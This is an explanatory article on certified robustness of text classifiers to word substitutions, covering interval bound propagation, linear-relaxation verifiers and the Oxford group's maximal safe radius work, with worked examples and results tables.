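# Certified robustness and guaranteed explanations for text classifiers and language models: the Oxford work

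## What a robustness certificate says, and how text reaches a neural network (to 2019)

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a text classifier, which gives each text one label from a fixed list, the property is usually that the label stays the same. The set usually consists of the original text and altered versions of it, such as ones with synonyms swapped in. Researchers first sought such proofs for neural networks that recognise images or advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. From 2020, Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford extended them to language, using definitions and tools that the group and others had developed by 2019.

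The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, includes the sentence "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides". A classifier rated it positive, but rated it negative when "gives" replaced "provides". In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) found this pair only by checking every synonym their rules allowed. They had first run HotFlip, an automatic attack that looks for damaging replacements, which did not change the rating.

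When an attack fails, either no harmful variant exists or the search missed it. In a test with typing errors, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on HotFlip's attacks, and it then labelled 74.9% of the test sentences correctly when attacked by HotFlip. When they tried every combination of up to three typos, only 25.8% of the sentences were labelled correctly in every case. HotFlip had therefore missed a harmful variant for about two thirds of the sentences that withstood its attack. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give a similar example from image recognition in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from ten random starts, could not make a small network misread a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found an equally small change that made the network read it as a two.

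Testing every variant of a sentence proves robustness, but it is practical only when there are few variants. The seven-word sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three typos, even if each typo can only replace a letter with one on a neighbouring key. The largest such set for any of the Treebank's test sentences has 1,436,026 variants. A certificate has to cover sets like these without testing each variant.

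### From words to points in space

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text classifier first needs a word embedding, which maps each word in a finite vocabulary to a vector (a list of real numbers). GloVe, a widely used embedding, derives its vectors from counts of which words occur near one another in a large body of text. If each vector has 300 numbers, a 100-word review becomes a single point with 30,000 coordinates. The network passes this point through its layers to compute a score for each label, and predicts the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie. The margin is the predicted label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If the input changes, the prediction stays the same as long as that label's margin remains above zero.

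Once texts are points, we can measure the distance between them, and two measures recur throughout this literature. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Between the points (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), the L2 distance is about 0.42 and the L-infinity distance is 0.3. The epsilon-ball around a point contains every point within distance epsilon of it. This ball is round under L2 and a box under L-infinity, where each coordinate can change by up to epsilon independently.

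These notions came to text from the study of images, where they fit well. A photograph with every pixel shifted by a hundredth of its range is still a photograph, so every point in a small ball around an image is also an image that a classifier might be given. The Oxford group's *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defines the maximal safe radius of an input as the minimum distance to an adversarial example, which is a nearby input that the network labels differently. No such input exists inside that radius. In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a traffic sign as "go right or straight" and, after a change of L2 distance 0.88, as "go left or straight". This proves that the maximal safe radius is at most 0.88, but the radius could be much smaller, because a closer adversarial example may exist.

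The radius describes how one network behaves around one input, such as a particular sign or review. Researchers who want a figure for the whole network average over many inputs.

### Why one settles for two bounds

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of inputs and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the set. A sound verifier never declares a set safe when it contains a counterexample. A complete verifier always returns either a proof that the set is safe or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the network is robust. Some verifiers, such as probabilistic ones, also relax soundness. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, put the usual chance of a false assurance from a probabilistic verifier at 0.01%.

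Completeness is expensive. Most of the networks in question use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Every ReLU is therefore in one of two states, and a network with n of them can force a verifier through 2^n separate cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that this is no accident of clumsy algorithms. They translated logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle one must find values, true (1) or false (0), that satisfy a list of clauses, where each clause names three alternatives and at least one must be true. The expression

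1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if any of the three alternatives is 1, and 0 if none is, so a tiny piece of network can evaluate one clause. A further node adds up the clauses. To ask whether any input drives that sum to its maximum is to ask whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for verifying ReLU networks would thus solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and nobody knows how to do that, nor do most computer scientists expect it. In technical terms, the verification problem is NP-complete, and computing the exact safe radius is NP-hard.

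Katz and colleagues still proved useful properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU nodes. But Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that checking a single input on a network of about that size could take a few hours. They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the radius to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons for the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all coordinates.

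It is still practical to bound the radius from above and below. Any changed input that flips the label gives an upper bound, which is its distance from the original. A sound but incomplete verifier gives a lower bound, which is the largest epsilon for which it can prove the whole ball safe. On small networks, the lower bounds of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum and were more than 10,000 times faster to compute. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) later applied the same approach to text, using linear relaxation for the lower bound and tree search for the upper.

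### Interval bound propagation on a small example

Suppose a classifier reads one word, embedded as the vector (0.6, 0.4), and its margin is 2a − b, where a and b are the two coordinates. The label holds as long as the margin is positive, and at this word the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The margin is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Its largest value is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The margin is therefore positive everywhere in this box, so the calculation certifies the label for all of the infinitely many points in it.

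A box of half-width epsilon can lower the margin by up to 2 × epsilon through a and 1 × epsilon through b, for a total of 3 × epsilon. The margin reaches zero when epsilon is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, which is the maximal safe radius under L-infinity. Under L2, the same word has a radius of 0.8 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.36, so a radius means little without the distance used to measure it.

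Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint and a half-width. A linear layer acts on the midpoints as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights. An increasing function such as ReLU maps the lower end of each interval to the new lower end and the upper end to the new upper end. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

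Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds, as the same example shows. Suppose the network computes its margin in two steps, first p = 3a and q = a + b, then p − q. The margin is still 2a − b, and a ReLU on p and q has no effect here because both are positive. With the box of 0.1, p lies between 1.5 and 2.1 and q between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest q from the lowest p and gives a minimum margin of 0.3, but the true minimum is 0.5. No single point in the box gives both values, because p is lowest when a is small and q is highest when a is large. Since interval arithmetic ignores this shared dependence on a, it certifies the network only up to epsilon = 0.16, which is a lower bound on the true radius of 0.27. If an attack found the point (0.3, 0.7), where the margin is −0.1, it would give an upper bound of 0.3.

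Every further layer can add slack of this kind, and on an ordinary network of any depth the intervals often become too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues addressed this during training. They computed worst-case scores, with the true label at its lower limit and all others at their upper limits, and penalised the network for errors on those scores as well as on the ordinary ones. They started with tiny boxes and widened them as training went on. Training networks this way made the crude intervals tight. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 of its range, the share of test images without a proof of correctness fell from 19.32%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%.

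### What changes when the input is text

Words are discrete, so almost none of the infinitely many points between two word vectors represents a word. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. The embedding maps each sentence to a point, but most points correspond to no sentence, so a verified ball may contain hardly any text.

Suppose the word at (0.6, 0.4) in the earlier example has two possible substitutes, one at (0.55, 0.45) and one at (0.9, 0.6). Their margins are 0.65 and 1.2, so neither swap flips the label. Yet the safe radius is only 0.27, because of a point near (0.33, 0.67) that corresponds to no word. The second substitute is at distance 0.3, so no certified ball can include it. The geometric guarantee therefore covers points that nobody can type but leaves out a harmless word. In 2021 and 2022, the Oxford group itself asked whether balls of this kind capture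 anything that matters in language.

Words with similar embeddings can have very different meanings. Embeddings are based on the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the surrounding words are identical, so standard embeddings put "hot" and "cold" close together. A classifier should react when one replaces the other. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) partly fixes this by adjusting already trained vectors to move known opposites apart, but it depends on existing lists of opposites.

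Finally, there are usually too many combinations of substitutions to test them all. If each word in a 20-word text has 8 substitutes, every position has nine options, counting the original word. That makes 9^20 texts, or about 1.2 × 10^19, and a computer that classified a billion of them a second would need nearly four centuries. Changing one word at a time gives only 160 variants, but a classifier that passes all 160 tests may still fail when two words change at once.

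### Two certificates from 2019

Two papers from September 2019 used interval bound propagation to certify robustness to combinations of substitutions. Both replaced the epsilon-ball with a list of permitted substitutions.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, Stanford, 2019) allows every word of a text to change at the same time. Its substitutes come from the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which changed a sentiment classifier's prediction in 97% of attempts while altering 14.7% of the words on average. The candidates for each word are its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, excluding any that are too far away. At test time, a language model also removes candidates that make the sentence too improbable, but in training the classifier has to withstand the full list. Under these rules,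 film reviews from the IMDB collection have a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271.

The first step is to find, for each word, the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its permitted substitutes. With the three vectors above, a runs from 0.55 to 0.9 and b from 0.4 to 0.6, so the margin is at least 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, and all three words are safe, including the one outside the ball. A text of 20 words needs 20 boxes, however many combinations of substitutes they contain. The next step is to propagate the boxes through the network. Jia and colleagues had to extend the method for this, because the recurrent networks (LSTMs) and attention layers of that period multiply uncertain numbers by one another, which a plain linear layer never does. To bound such a product, one computes the four products of the interval ends and keeps the smallest and the largest. Softmax, which turns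 scores into proportions, gives an item its highest proportion when that item's score is at its upper end and all the others are at their lower ends.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. The best network was a convolutional one, which scans the text in short windows. On 1,000 test reviews, it was provably correct on every permitted variant for 74.2% of the reviews. When a genetic algorithm searched for damaging combinations, the network stayed correct on 75.0%. The true share must lie between those two figures, which are only 0.8 points apart. A network of the same design with ordinary training scored 7.9% under attack and 0.1% certified. Adding random variants to the training data raised the score under attack to 35.2% but the certified share only to 0.3%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the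 best results were 75.0% under attack and 72.7% certified. The 1,000 certificates for the convolutional network took five seconds to compute, while the attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Obtaining the proofs lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The proofs also depended on an extra layer that let training reshape the word vectors and so tighten the boxes around substitutes. Without this layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

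The significance of the 74.2% depends on the substitution lists, since the proof assumes that a permitted swap leaves the right answer unchanged. Jia and colleagues relied on earlier human judgements that it mostly does. In the altered reviews they print, "favorite" harmlessly becomes "favourite", but "incredible", meant as praise, becomes "unthinkable", and "how times" becomes "how period". A chain of similar words can also connect words with very different meanings. They considered giving all neighbouring words one shared vector, which would have made robustness automatic, but found that links from neighbour to neighbour would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Words outside that vocabulary have no substitutes, so they deleted them from the reviews first to prevent a classifier from earning certificates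 by using only those words.

Huang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, allowed at most δ swaps per text. They took synonyms from a database of paraphrases, filtered by part of speech, and typos from adjacent keys. They used a tighter shape than a box per word, which would also admit texts in which every word has changed. If x is the point for the original text and d₁, d₂ and so on are the displacements that single swaps cause, a text with δ swaps lies at x plus δ of these displacements. That point is the average of δ points of the form x + δ·dᵢ, and an average of points always lies inside the shape that they span. So the shape with corners at x and at x + δ·dᵢ for every possible single swap contains every text with up to δ swaps. It has only one corner per single swap, plus one for the original. The method passes each corner through the first layer, records the smallest and largest value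 of every neuron, and passes these intervals through the remaining layers.

On the typo task from the start of this section, a network trained against these bounds classified 73.1% of sentences correctly under both HotFlip and exhaustive search, compared with 25.8% under exhaustive search for the network trained on attacks. Its ordinary accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for normal training. With synonyms the benefit was much smaller, with 76.5% correct under exhaustive search compared with 74.6% for training on attacks. The synonym lists were short, so a sentence with three swaps had at most 5,136 variants, few enough for an attack to search fairly well. Certified training helped more on the typo task, where there were too many variants for an attack to search well.

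The choice of embedding also affected how many sentences the method could verify. With counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together, the share rose by up to 33.2% for an ordinarily trained network, because the shapes passed through the layers were smaller.

Both methods worked on small networks. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow convolutional and fully connected networks and expected the intervals to loosen with depth. In the Stanford experiments the LSTM, whose chain of computation grows with the length of the review, reached 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, eleven points below the convolutional network. By then the strongest language systems were far deeper. One was BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on large amounts of text before it was adapted to particular tasks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtained a certificate for BERT by classifying many copies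 of a text with randomly substituted words and deriving a statistical guarantee from the answers, without analysing the network's interior.

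## 2020: the maximal safe radius carried over to word embeddings

Both certificates from 2019 needed a list of permitted substitutes and a network trained to be easy to verify. In 2020 La Malfa and colleagues, a team of five researchers at Oxford and one at the London company Genie AI, studied ordinary text classifiers that had not been trained for verification. They asked how far the vectors of chosen words can move before the label changes, and computed a lower bound on this distance with a verifier and an upper bound by searching through real words. Their method doesn't need a list of synonyms in advance, but its users must then work out what a distance in the embedding means in terms of words.

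### The radius for a chosen set of words

La Malfa and colleagues rescaled each of the d coordinates of a word vector so that its values across the vocabulary run from 0 to 1, which places every word inside a cube with sides of length 1. They then chose an index set I, which lists the positions in the text where words may change. Their ball around an embedded text x contains every point x′ that agrees with x at all positions outside I and lies within distance ε of x at the positions in I. For a network N, the definition reads:

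MSR(N, x) = the largest ε such that N gives every x′ in Ball(x, ε) the same label as x.

If I contains a single position, the radius measures how far that word can move while the rest of the text stays fixed. A 20-word sentence has 20 single-word radii, plus one for every pair of words, every triple and so on. When I contains several positions, the distance covers all their coordinates together, so under L2, moving one word further reduces how far the others can move. Under L-infinity, each coordinate of each word can move by the full ε.

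Raw radii from different embeddings are hard to compare because the longest distance across the cube grows with the number of dimensions, d. Under L2, this distance for one word is the square root of d, which is 2.24 for 5 dimensions and 10 for 100. La Malfa and colleagues call it the diameter of the embedding and divide the radius by it. If the result exceeds 1, the ball contains the whole cube, and no replacement for the words in I can change the label, whether a synonym, an antonym or nonsense.

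### Two lines around every neuron

The Oxford group adapted two existing verifiers to compute the lower bound. Both use linear relaxation, which gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it tracks how each value inside the network depends on the input.

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, developed the method for convolutional networks. Suppose we know that the number y entering a neuron lies between l and u. CNN-Cert encloses the neuron's activation function σ between two straight lines over that range:

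α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

The lines are easy to draw for ReLU. If l and u have the same sign, ReLU is a straight line over the range, so the bounds are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works as the lower line.

The method then works backwards from the output. A score in the last layer is a weighted sum of neurons. To bound it from above, CNN-Cert replaces each neuron by its upper line where the weight is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative. That leaves a linear expression in the numbers of the layer before, which are themselves weighted sums of earlier neurons, so the same replacement applies again. When it reaches the input, the score lies between two linear functions of x:

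A_L·x + B_L ≤ score ≤ A_U·x + B_U.

The smallest value of a linear function A_L·x + B_L over an ε-ball around the original input x₀ is A_L·x₀ + B_L − ε‖A_L‖, where ‖A_L‖ is the ordinary length of the coefficient vector for an L2 ball and the sum of the absolute coefficients for an L-infinity ball. CNN-Cert declares the ball safe if the lowest possible score of the predicted label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. It finds each neuron's range [l, u] by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron. These ranges widen with ε, so no formula gives the largest safe ε directly. CNN-Cert finds it by bisection, raising ε if the ball is declared safe and lowering it otherwise.

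La Malfa and colleagues needed one change to handle text, which was to vary only the words in I and hold the coordinates of all other words at their original values. The coefficients of these fixed words still contribute to A_L·x₀, but not to the term that ε multiplies.

### A classifier with one coordinate

A small example shows what the lines gain and what they cannot mend. Let each word be a single number, leave out the rescaling, and let the classifier's margin be

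f(x) = 0.5 + x − ReLU(x).

The original word is at x = 0, where the margin is 0.5. For positive x, the last two terms cancel and the margin stays at 0.5. For negative x, the ReLU is zero and the margin is 0.5 + x, which reaches zero at x = −0.5. The maximal safe radius is therefore 0.5.

For x between −ε and ε, interval arithmetic bounds x below by −ε and ReLU(x) above by ε. Combining these bounds gives a margin of at least 0.5 − 2ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.25. As in the earlier example, no single x produces both extremes.

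For the linear bound, the ReLU enters with a minus sign, so the upper line matters. It runs from (−ε, 0) to (ε, ε), which gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + ε)/2. Substituting it in,

f(x) ≥ 0.5 + x − (x + ε)/2 = 0.5 + x/2 − ε/2.

The minimum is 0.5 − ε, at x = −ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.5, so the linear bound certifies the true radius, twice what interval bounds can certify. It does better because it combines the two terms in x before taking the minimum.

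Now suppose that the nearest other word in the vocabulary lies at −0.7. Its margin is −0.2, so the swap flips the label and gives an upper bound of 0.7. The verifier has found the exact radius, 0.5, but a gap of 0.2 remains between the two bounds. A better verifier could not close it, because the label does change at −0.5, where there is no word. The embedding gap is complete here, since the certified ball contains only the original word.

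On real networks the lines are seldom exact. Each neuron that may be on or off adds a little slack, which compounds from layer to layer. Boopathy and colleagues could compute the true radius only for a handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 20 nodes each. The true radius averaged 0.083 under L-infinity, and CNN-Cert certified 0.037, a bit less than half. On a seven-layer convolutional network, the certified radius was 0.0079 and the smallest change that an attack found was 0.1902, about 24 times as large, so the true radius could be anywhere between the two.

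### Planes for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising what it has read so far. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended the linear method to such networks. A plain recurrent network needs only the two lines per neuron, applied backwards through the words as CNN-Cert applies them through layers. The LSTM, the most common recurrent design of the time, also contains gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to admit. Each gate is multiplied by another varying number, so the product depends on two quantities and no pair of lines can enclose it.

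Ko and colleagues enclose the product between two planes. Flat planes at the product's highest and lowest values are always valid bounds, but like interval arithmetic they capture only its range. Tilted planes also capture how the product changes with each of the two quantities. POPQORN searches for good tilted planes by gradient descent, separately for every gate product, which makes it slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, computing bounds for 1,000 digit images took about four hours when the LSTM read each image in four steps and a day when it read each in fourteen.

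Ko and colleagues had already applied the method to single words. They trained an LSTM to classify questions by the type of answer expected, then computed an L2 radius for each word while holding the others fixed. The word "name" had one of the three smallest radii in a question about an entity, as did "mountain" in a question about a location. The Oxford paper adopts the idea of one radius per word and the suggestion that a small radius marks an important word.

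### Searching for real words that flip the label

La Malfa and colleagues searched for an upper bound with Monte Carlo Tree Search, a method used in programs that play board games. It explores a large tree of options by sampling and puts more effort into the branches that have done well so far. A gradient attack could have supplied an upper bound from any point in the cube, but they wanted texts that a person might write.

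Each node on the first level of the tree represents changing one particular word of the text, and each of its children represents changing that word and one more. Each round has four steps.

1. Select the node v with the highest value of Q(v)/N(v) + α√(2 ln N(v′)/N(v)), where N counts visits, v′ is the parent of v, and Q measures how far changes at v have lowered the network's confidence. The first term favours nodes that have worked, and the second those that the search has rarely tried. The weight α was 0.5.
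2. Expand the node by adding a child for each further word that could change.
3. Simulate by sampling 1,000 replacements at each child and running the altered texts through the network. Any text that receives a new label goes into the results.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree.

The group scored a node by the largest drop in confidence among its samples. Using the average drop worked a little worse, because one very effective replacement barely changes the average when a thousand others are harmless.

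Replacements come from the 1,000 or 10,000 words nearest to the original in L2 distance, and the sampling favours closer words. A part-of-speech tagger then removes candidates that would break the grammar, though it allows some changes in part of speech, such as an adjective replacing a noun. The upper bound is the distance from the original word to the closest replacement that flips the label.

With unlimited rounds, the search would find a damaging replacement among its candidates if one existed. In practice it stops after exploring a fixed share of the tree, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The upper bounds it finds on the radius are valid but probably not tight, because it considers only the embeddings of actual words.

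The successful substitutions are easier to judge than the radii because people can read them. A convolutional classifier rated "this is art paying homage to art" positive, but rated it negative when "graffiti" replaced "art". It rated "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" negative, but positive when "gratifying" and "decently" replaced "horrible" and "horribly", although most readers would still take the new sentence as a complaint. The predicted topic of a headline about Dell leaving part of the Chinese computer market changed from science and technology to world news when "u.s." replaced "china" and, separately, when "misses" replaced "exits".

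The network's confidence mattered a good deal in the paper's examples. The network was only 53% confident in its label for the Dell item, and for 47 of the item's 48 words the search found a replacement that flipped the label. It was 86% confident about another technology item, and the search found no such replacement for any of the 42 words. Some of the replacements are poor English despite the filter, such as "founds" for "lowend".

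### What the group measured

The experiments used film reviews from IMDB and the Treebank, and news items from AG News, which has four topics, and NEWS, which has seven. The networks took at most 100 words of an IMDB review, 25 of a Treebank sentence, 49 of an AG News item and 14 of a NEWS item. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so a certificate for an IMDB review usually covers only a shortened version of it.

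The group trained more than 20 classifiers, either three-layer convolutional networks or LSTMs with 256 hidden units, and deliberately left them untuned to measure a baseline. Some used word vectors from GloVe or from a version of GloVe built on Twitter posts. Others used vectors trained from scratch with the classifier, which the paper calls Keras embeddings after the software library. These capture whether words are positive or negative but little else of their meaning. Averages cover 100 texts per collection.

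The clearest trend concerns the number of dimensions. These are the single-word lower bounds for convolutional networks with Keras embeddings on the Treebank:

| Dimensions | Accuracy | Certified L2 radius | Divided by diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.623 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 75.6% | 0.449 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 75.7% | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 81.1% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0.023 | 0.002 |

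The average certified radius is more than a quarter of the embedding's diameter with 5 dimensions, but a five-hundredth of it with 100. Part of the fall is due to the growing diameter, but the raw radius also shrinks by a factor of 27. La Malfa and colleagues point to earlier work that links adversarial examples to the dimension of the input. Accuracy rises as the radius falls, so the verifier can prove least about the classifiers one would choose to use. The averages are based on about 2,500 measurements, from 25 positions in each of 100 sentences. Treebank sentences average only 17 words, so the figures seem to include positions that hold padding.

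Longer texts had larger safe radii. With 50-dimensional Keras embeddings, the normalised lower bound was 0.055 on IMDB and 0.004 on the Treebank. The group's explanation is that the evidence in a long review is spread over many words, while the classification of a short sentence may depend on one or two.

In the paper's strongest result, the lower bound exceeded the diameter of the embedding on some IMDB reviews. So for these reviews, CNN-Cert proved that replacing any one word with any of the 88,587 words in the vocabulary would not change the classifier's label. The certificate doesn't depend on a list of synonyms or on assumptions about which swaps preserve meaning. The classifiers used small Keras embeddings, with 10 dimensions in one reported case, and were 79% accurate on IMDB.

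When only one word changes, though, checking every variant directly is an alternative to a proof of this kind. A 100-word review has about 8.9 million single-word variants under that vocabulary, and a small network can classify all of them. The answer would be exact and would cover only real words. If two words change at once, there are about 4 × 10¹³ variants, too many to check directly, so a certificate would be more useful. But the bounds shrink as more words change. On AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the L-infinity lower bound averaged 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five. The bound is almost inversely proportional to the number of words, as expected from the linear formula, because every word in I adds its own coefficients to the term that ε multiplies.

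### What the two averages contain

In the main comparison, the lower and upper bounds on the maximal safe radius appear far apart. On the Treebank with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the lower bound averages 0.007 of the diameter and the upper bound averages 0.646. Taken at face value, these averages leave a range of about two orders of magnitude for the true radius.

Most of that gap comes from a convention. When the search found no damaging replacement for a word, La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter, a value of 1, as its upper bound. They state this openly, and their appendix gives the average distance for successful flips alone, which on the Treebank is 0.385 before normalisation, or 0.054 of the diameter. The search succeeded for 37.4% of the words, so the weighted average is 0.374 × 0.054 + 0.626 × 1 = 0.646, which matches the reported figure and comes almost entirely from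 words for which the search found no replacement.

The same calculation reproduces the upper bounds for the other collections. The flip distances below are the appendix figures divided by the diameter, which is 7.07 for all of these 50-dimensional embeddings.

| Texts and embedding | Lower bound | Words with a flip found | Average distance of those flips | Reported upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
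| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.986 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.055 | 0.951 |
| Treebank, Keras | 0.004 | 19.9% | 0.063 | 0.813 |
| Treebank, GloVe | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.054 | 0.646 |
| AG News, Keras | 0.002 | 15.6% | 0.056 | 0.852 |
| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.062 | 0.898 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.057 | 0.679 |

The distance at which a flip occurs varies only from 0.054 to 0.063. The reported upper bound varies much more and is close to one minus the share of words for which the search succeeded, so it is better read as a failure rate for the attack than as a distance. A fairer comparison for the Treebank with GloVe is 0.007 against 0.054, a factor of about eight, although the first average covers all words and the second only those that proved easy to attack.

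The two measures can also rank the embeddings' robustness differently. On the Treebank, the lower bound is higher for GloVe (0.007) than for Keras (0.004), but the search found a damaging single-word replacement in 81.1% of the sentences with GloVe and 52.2% with Keras. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the lower bounds that Keras embeddings are more robust on long texts and GloVe on short ones. The search results support that conclusion on AG News and IMDB, but not on the Treebank. Because the search tries actual words, its results are closer to what a user would experience.

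Most of the certified balls probably contain no word other than the original. This is an estimate, because the paper does not report the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour. For the Treebank with GloVe, the raw certified radius is 0.053 in a space of 50 dimensions, which corresponds to moving every coordinate by about 0.75% of its range. Two different words would need nearly identical vectors to lie that close together. The flips that the search found were about seven times as far away. If the balls do contain only the original word, their certificates are true but cover no substitutions.

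IMDB with Keras embeddings looks better. Its average certified radius, 0.055 of the diameter, is almost as large as the average distance of the flips, 0.058, so the balls plausibly reach other real words. Counting the vocabulary items inside each word's certified ball would have shown whether they do, with little computation.

### Whether the embedding or the verifier is responsible

La Malfa and colleagues attribute the strength of Keras embeddings on long reviews to how these embeddings place words. They are trained only on the classification task, so "good" ends up near "nice" and "better", and a small perturbation stays among words of the same polarity. GloVe tends to put opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together. This accounts for the IMDB results, but it also implies that Keras should have an advantage on short texts, where the lower bounds show the reverse.

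The group then repeated the AG News measurements with counter-fitted vectors. With 5-dimensional Keras embeddings the average L-infinity lower bound doubled, from 0.072 to 0.145, and with 10-dimensional ones it more than tripled, from 0.026 to 0.088. With 50-dimensional GloVe it rose only slightly, from 0.040 to 0.043, and with 50-dimensional Twitter vectors it fell from 0.050 to 0.033. For counter-fitted 100-dimensional GloVe, the computation was too heavy to give any bound.

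The large gains from counter-fitting went mostly to classifiers that were already robust but had low accuracy. With 5-dimensional Keras vectors, the AG News classifier was right 41.4% of the time before counter-fitting and 46.4% after; guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The GloVe classifiers, which were 88% to 90% accurate, gained almost nothing. The spread between texts was also about as large as the averages.

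The lower bounds for LSTMs are smallest at the first words of a text and grow towards the end, while those for convolutional networks show no such trend. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a change to the first word in an LSTM alters the hidden state and with it every later step, whereas a convolutional network processes each window of words independently. Ko and colleagues had seen something similar with handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, where points late in the drawing tolerated larger changes than early ones. They reasoned that a point affects only what comes after it.

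The comparison cannot separate this cause from a second possible one. A change to the first word passes through more gates than a change to the last, and POPQORN replaces each gate product with planes that are slightly too wide. Its bound for an early word will be looser even if the network is equally sensitive throughout. In Ko and colleagues' digit experiments, the slack grew with sequence length. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the L2 change that an attack needed was about 6 times the certified radius when the network read the image in 4 steps and about 15 times when it read it in 14. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that a later verifier, Cert-RNN, obtained tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran at least 19 times faster, so some of the slack came from POPQORN. Counting how often the search succeeds at each position would help to decide between the two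 explanations, because that count does not depend on the verifier.

### The radius as a measure of a word's importance

A slight change to a word with a small safe radius might change the classifier's output, so La Malfa and colleagues used the lower bound on the radius to mark the words on which a classification depends. They compared the result with LIME, a widely used tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a linear model whose weights measure each word's importance. A linear model can miss a decision boundary that bends sharply near the text. The Oxford group argued that a certified radius accounts for such bends, though it takes more computation.

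The paper gives two examples where the radius and LIME disagree. In a positive IMDB review, the radius marked "many" as important and LIME did not. The group's tree search then found that replacing "many" with "worst" changed the classification to negative. In a health item from the NEWS dataset, classified by an LSTM, the radius marked a colon as important and LIME did not.

Two cases are too few to show how often either method is right. In the check on "many", the substitute "worst" is strongly negative and might have flipped the review from several other positions, in which case the flip reflects the choice of "worst" more than the importance of "many". LIME estimates how much the present word contributes to the score, while the radius indicates how close the nearest damaging vector is in that position. A word may therefore contribute nothing and still occupy a position where another word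 would change the prediction. LIME is better suited to explaining why a review came out positive, and the radius to assessing the risk of tampering. Since the lower bounds for LSTMs are smallest at the start of a text, a ranking based on them will also tend to favour early words, whether or not the network relies more on them.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that their ball contains points that don't correspond to any sensible text, and that the radius suits some embeddings better than others. When the vectors are learned alongside the classifier, distance is a reasonable guide to similarity for the task. With high-dimensional GloVe vectors, a single distance between two words no longer holds enough information, and they write that the radius may lose its effectiveness unless one adds other factors, such as context.

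The search only replaces words one for one, so it doesn't cover insertions, deletions or rephrasings. When several words change at once, the success rates are estimates from random samples, because trying all combinations quickly takes too much computation. On the Treebank with GloVe, the estimated share of sentences flipped rises from 81.1% with one replacement to 97.6% with four.

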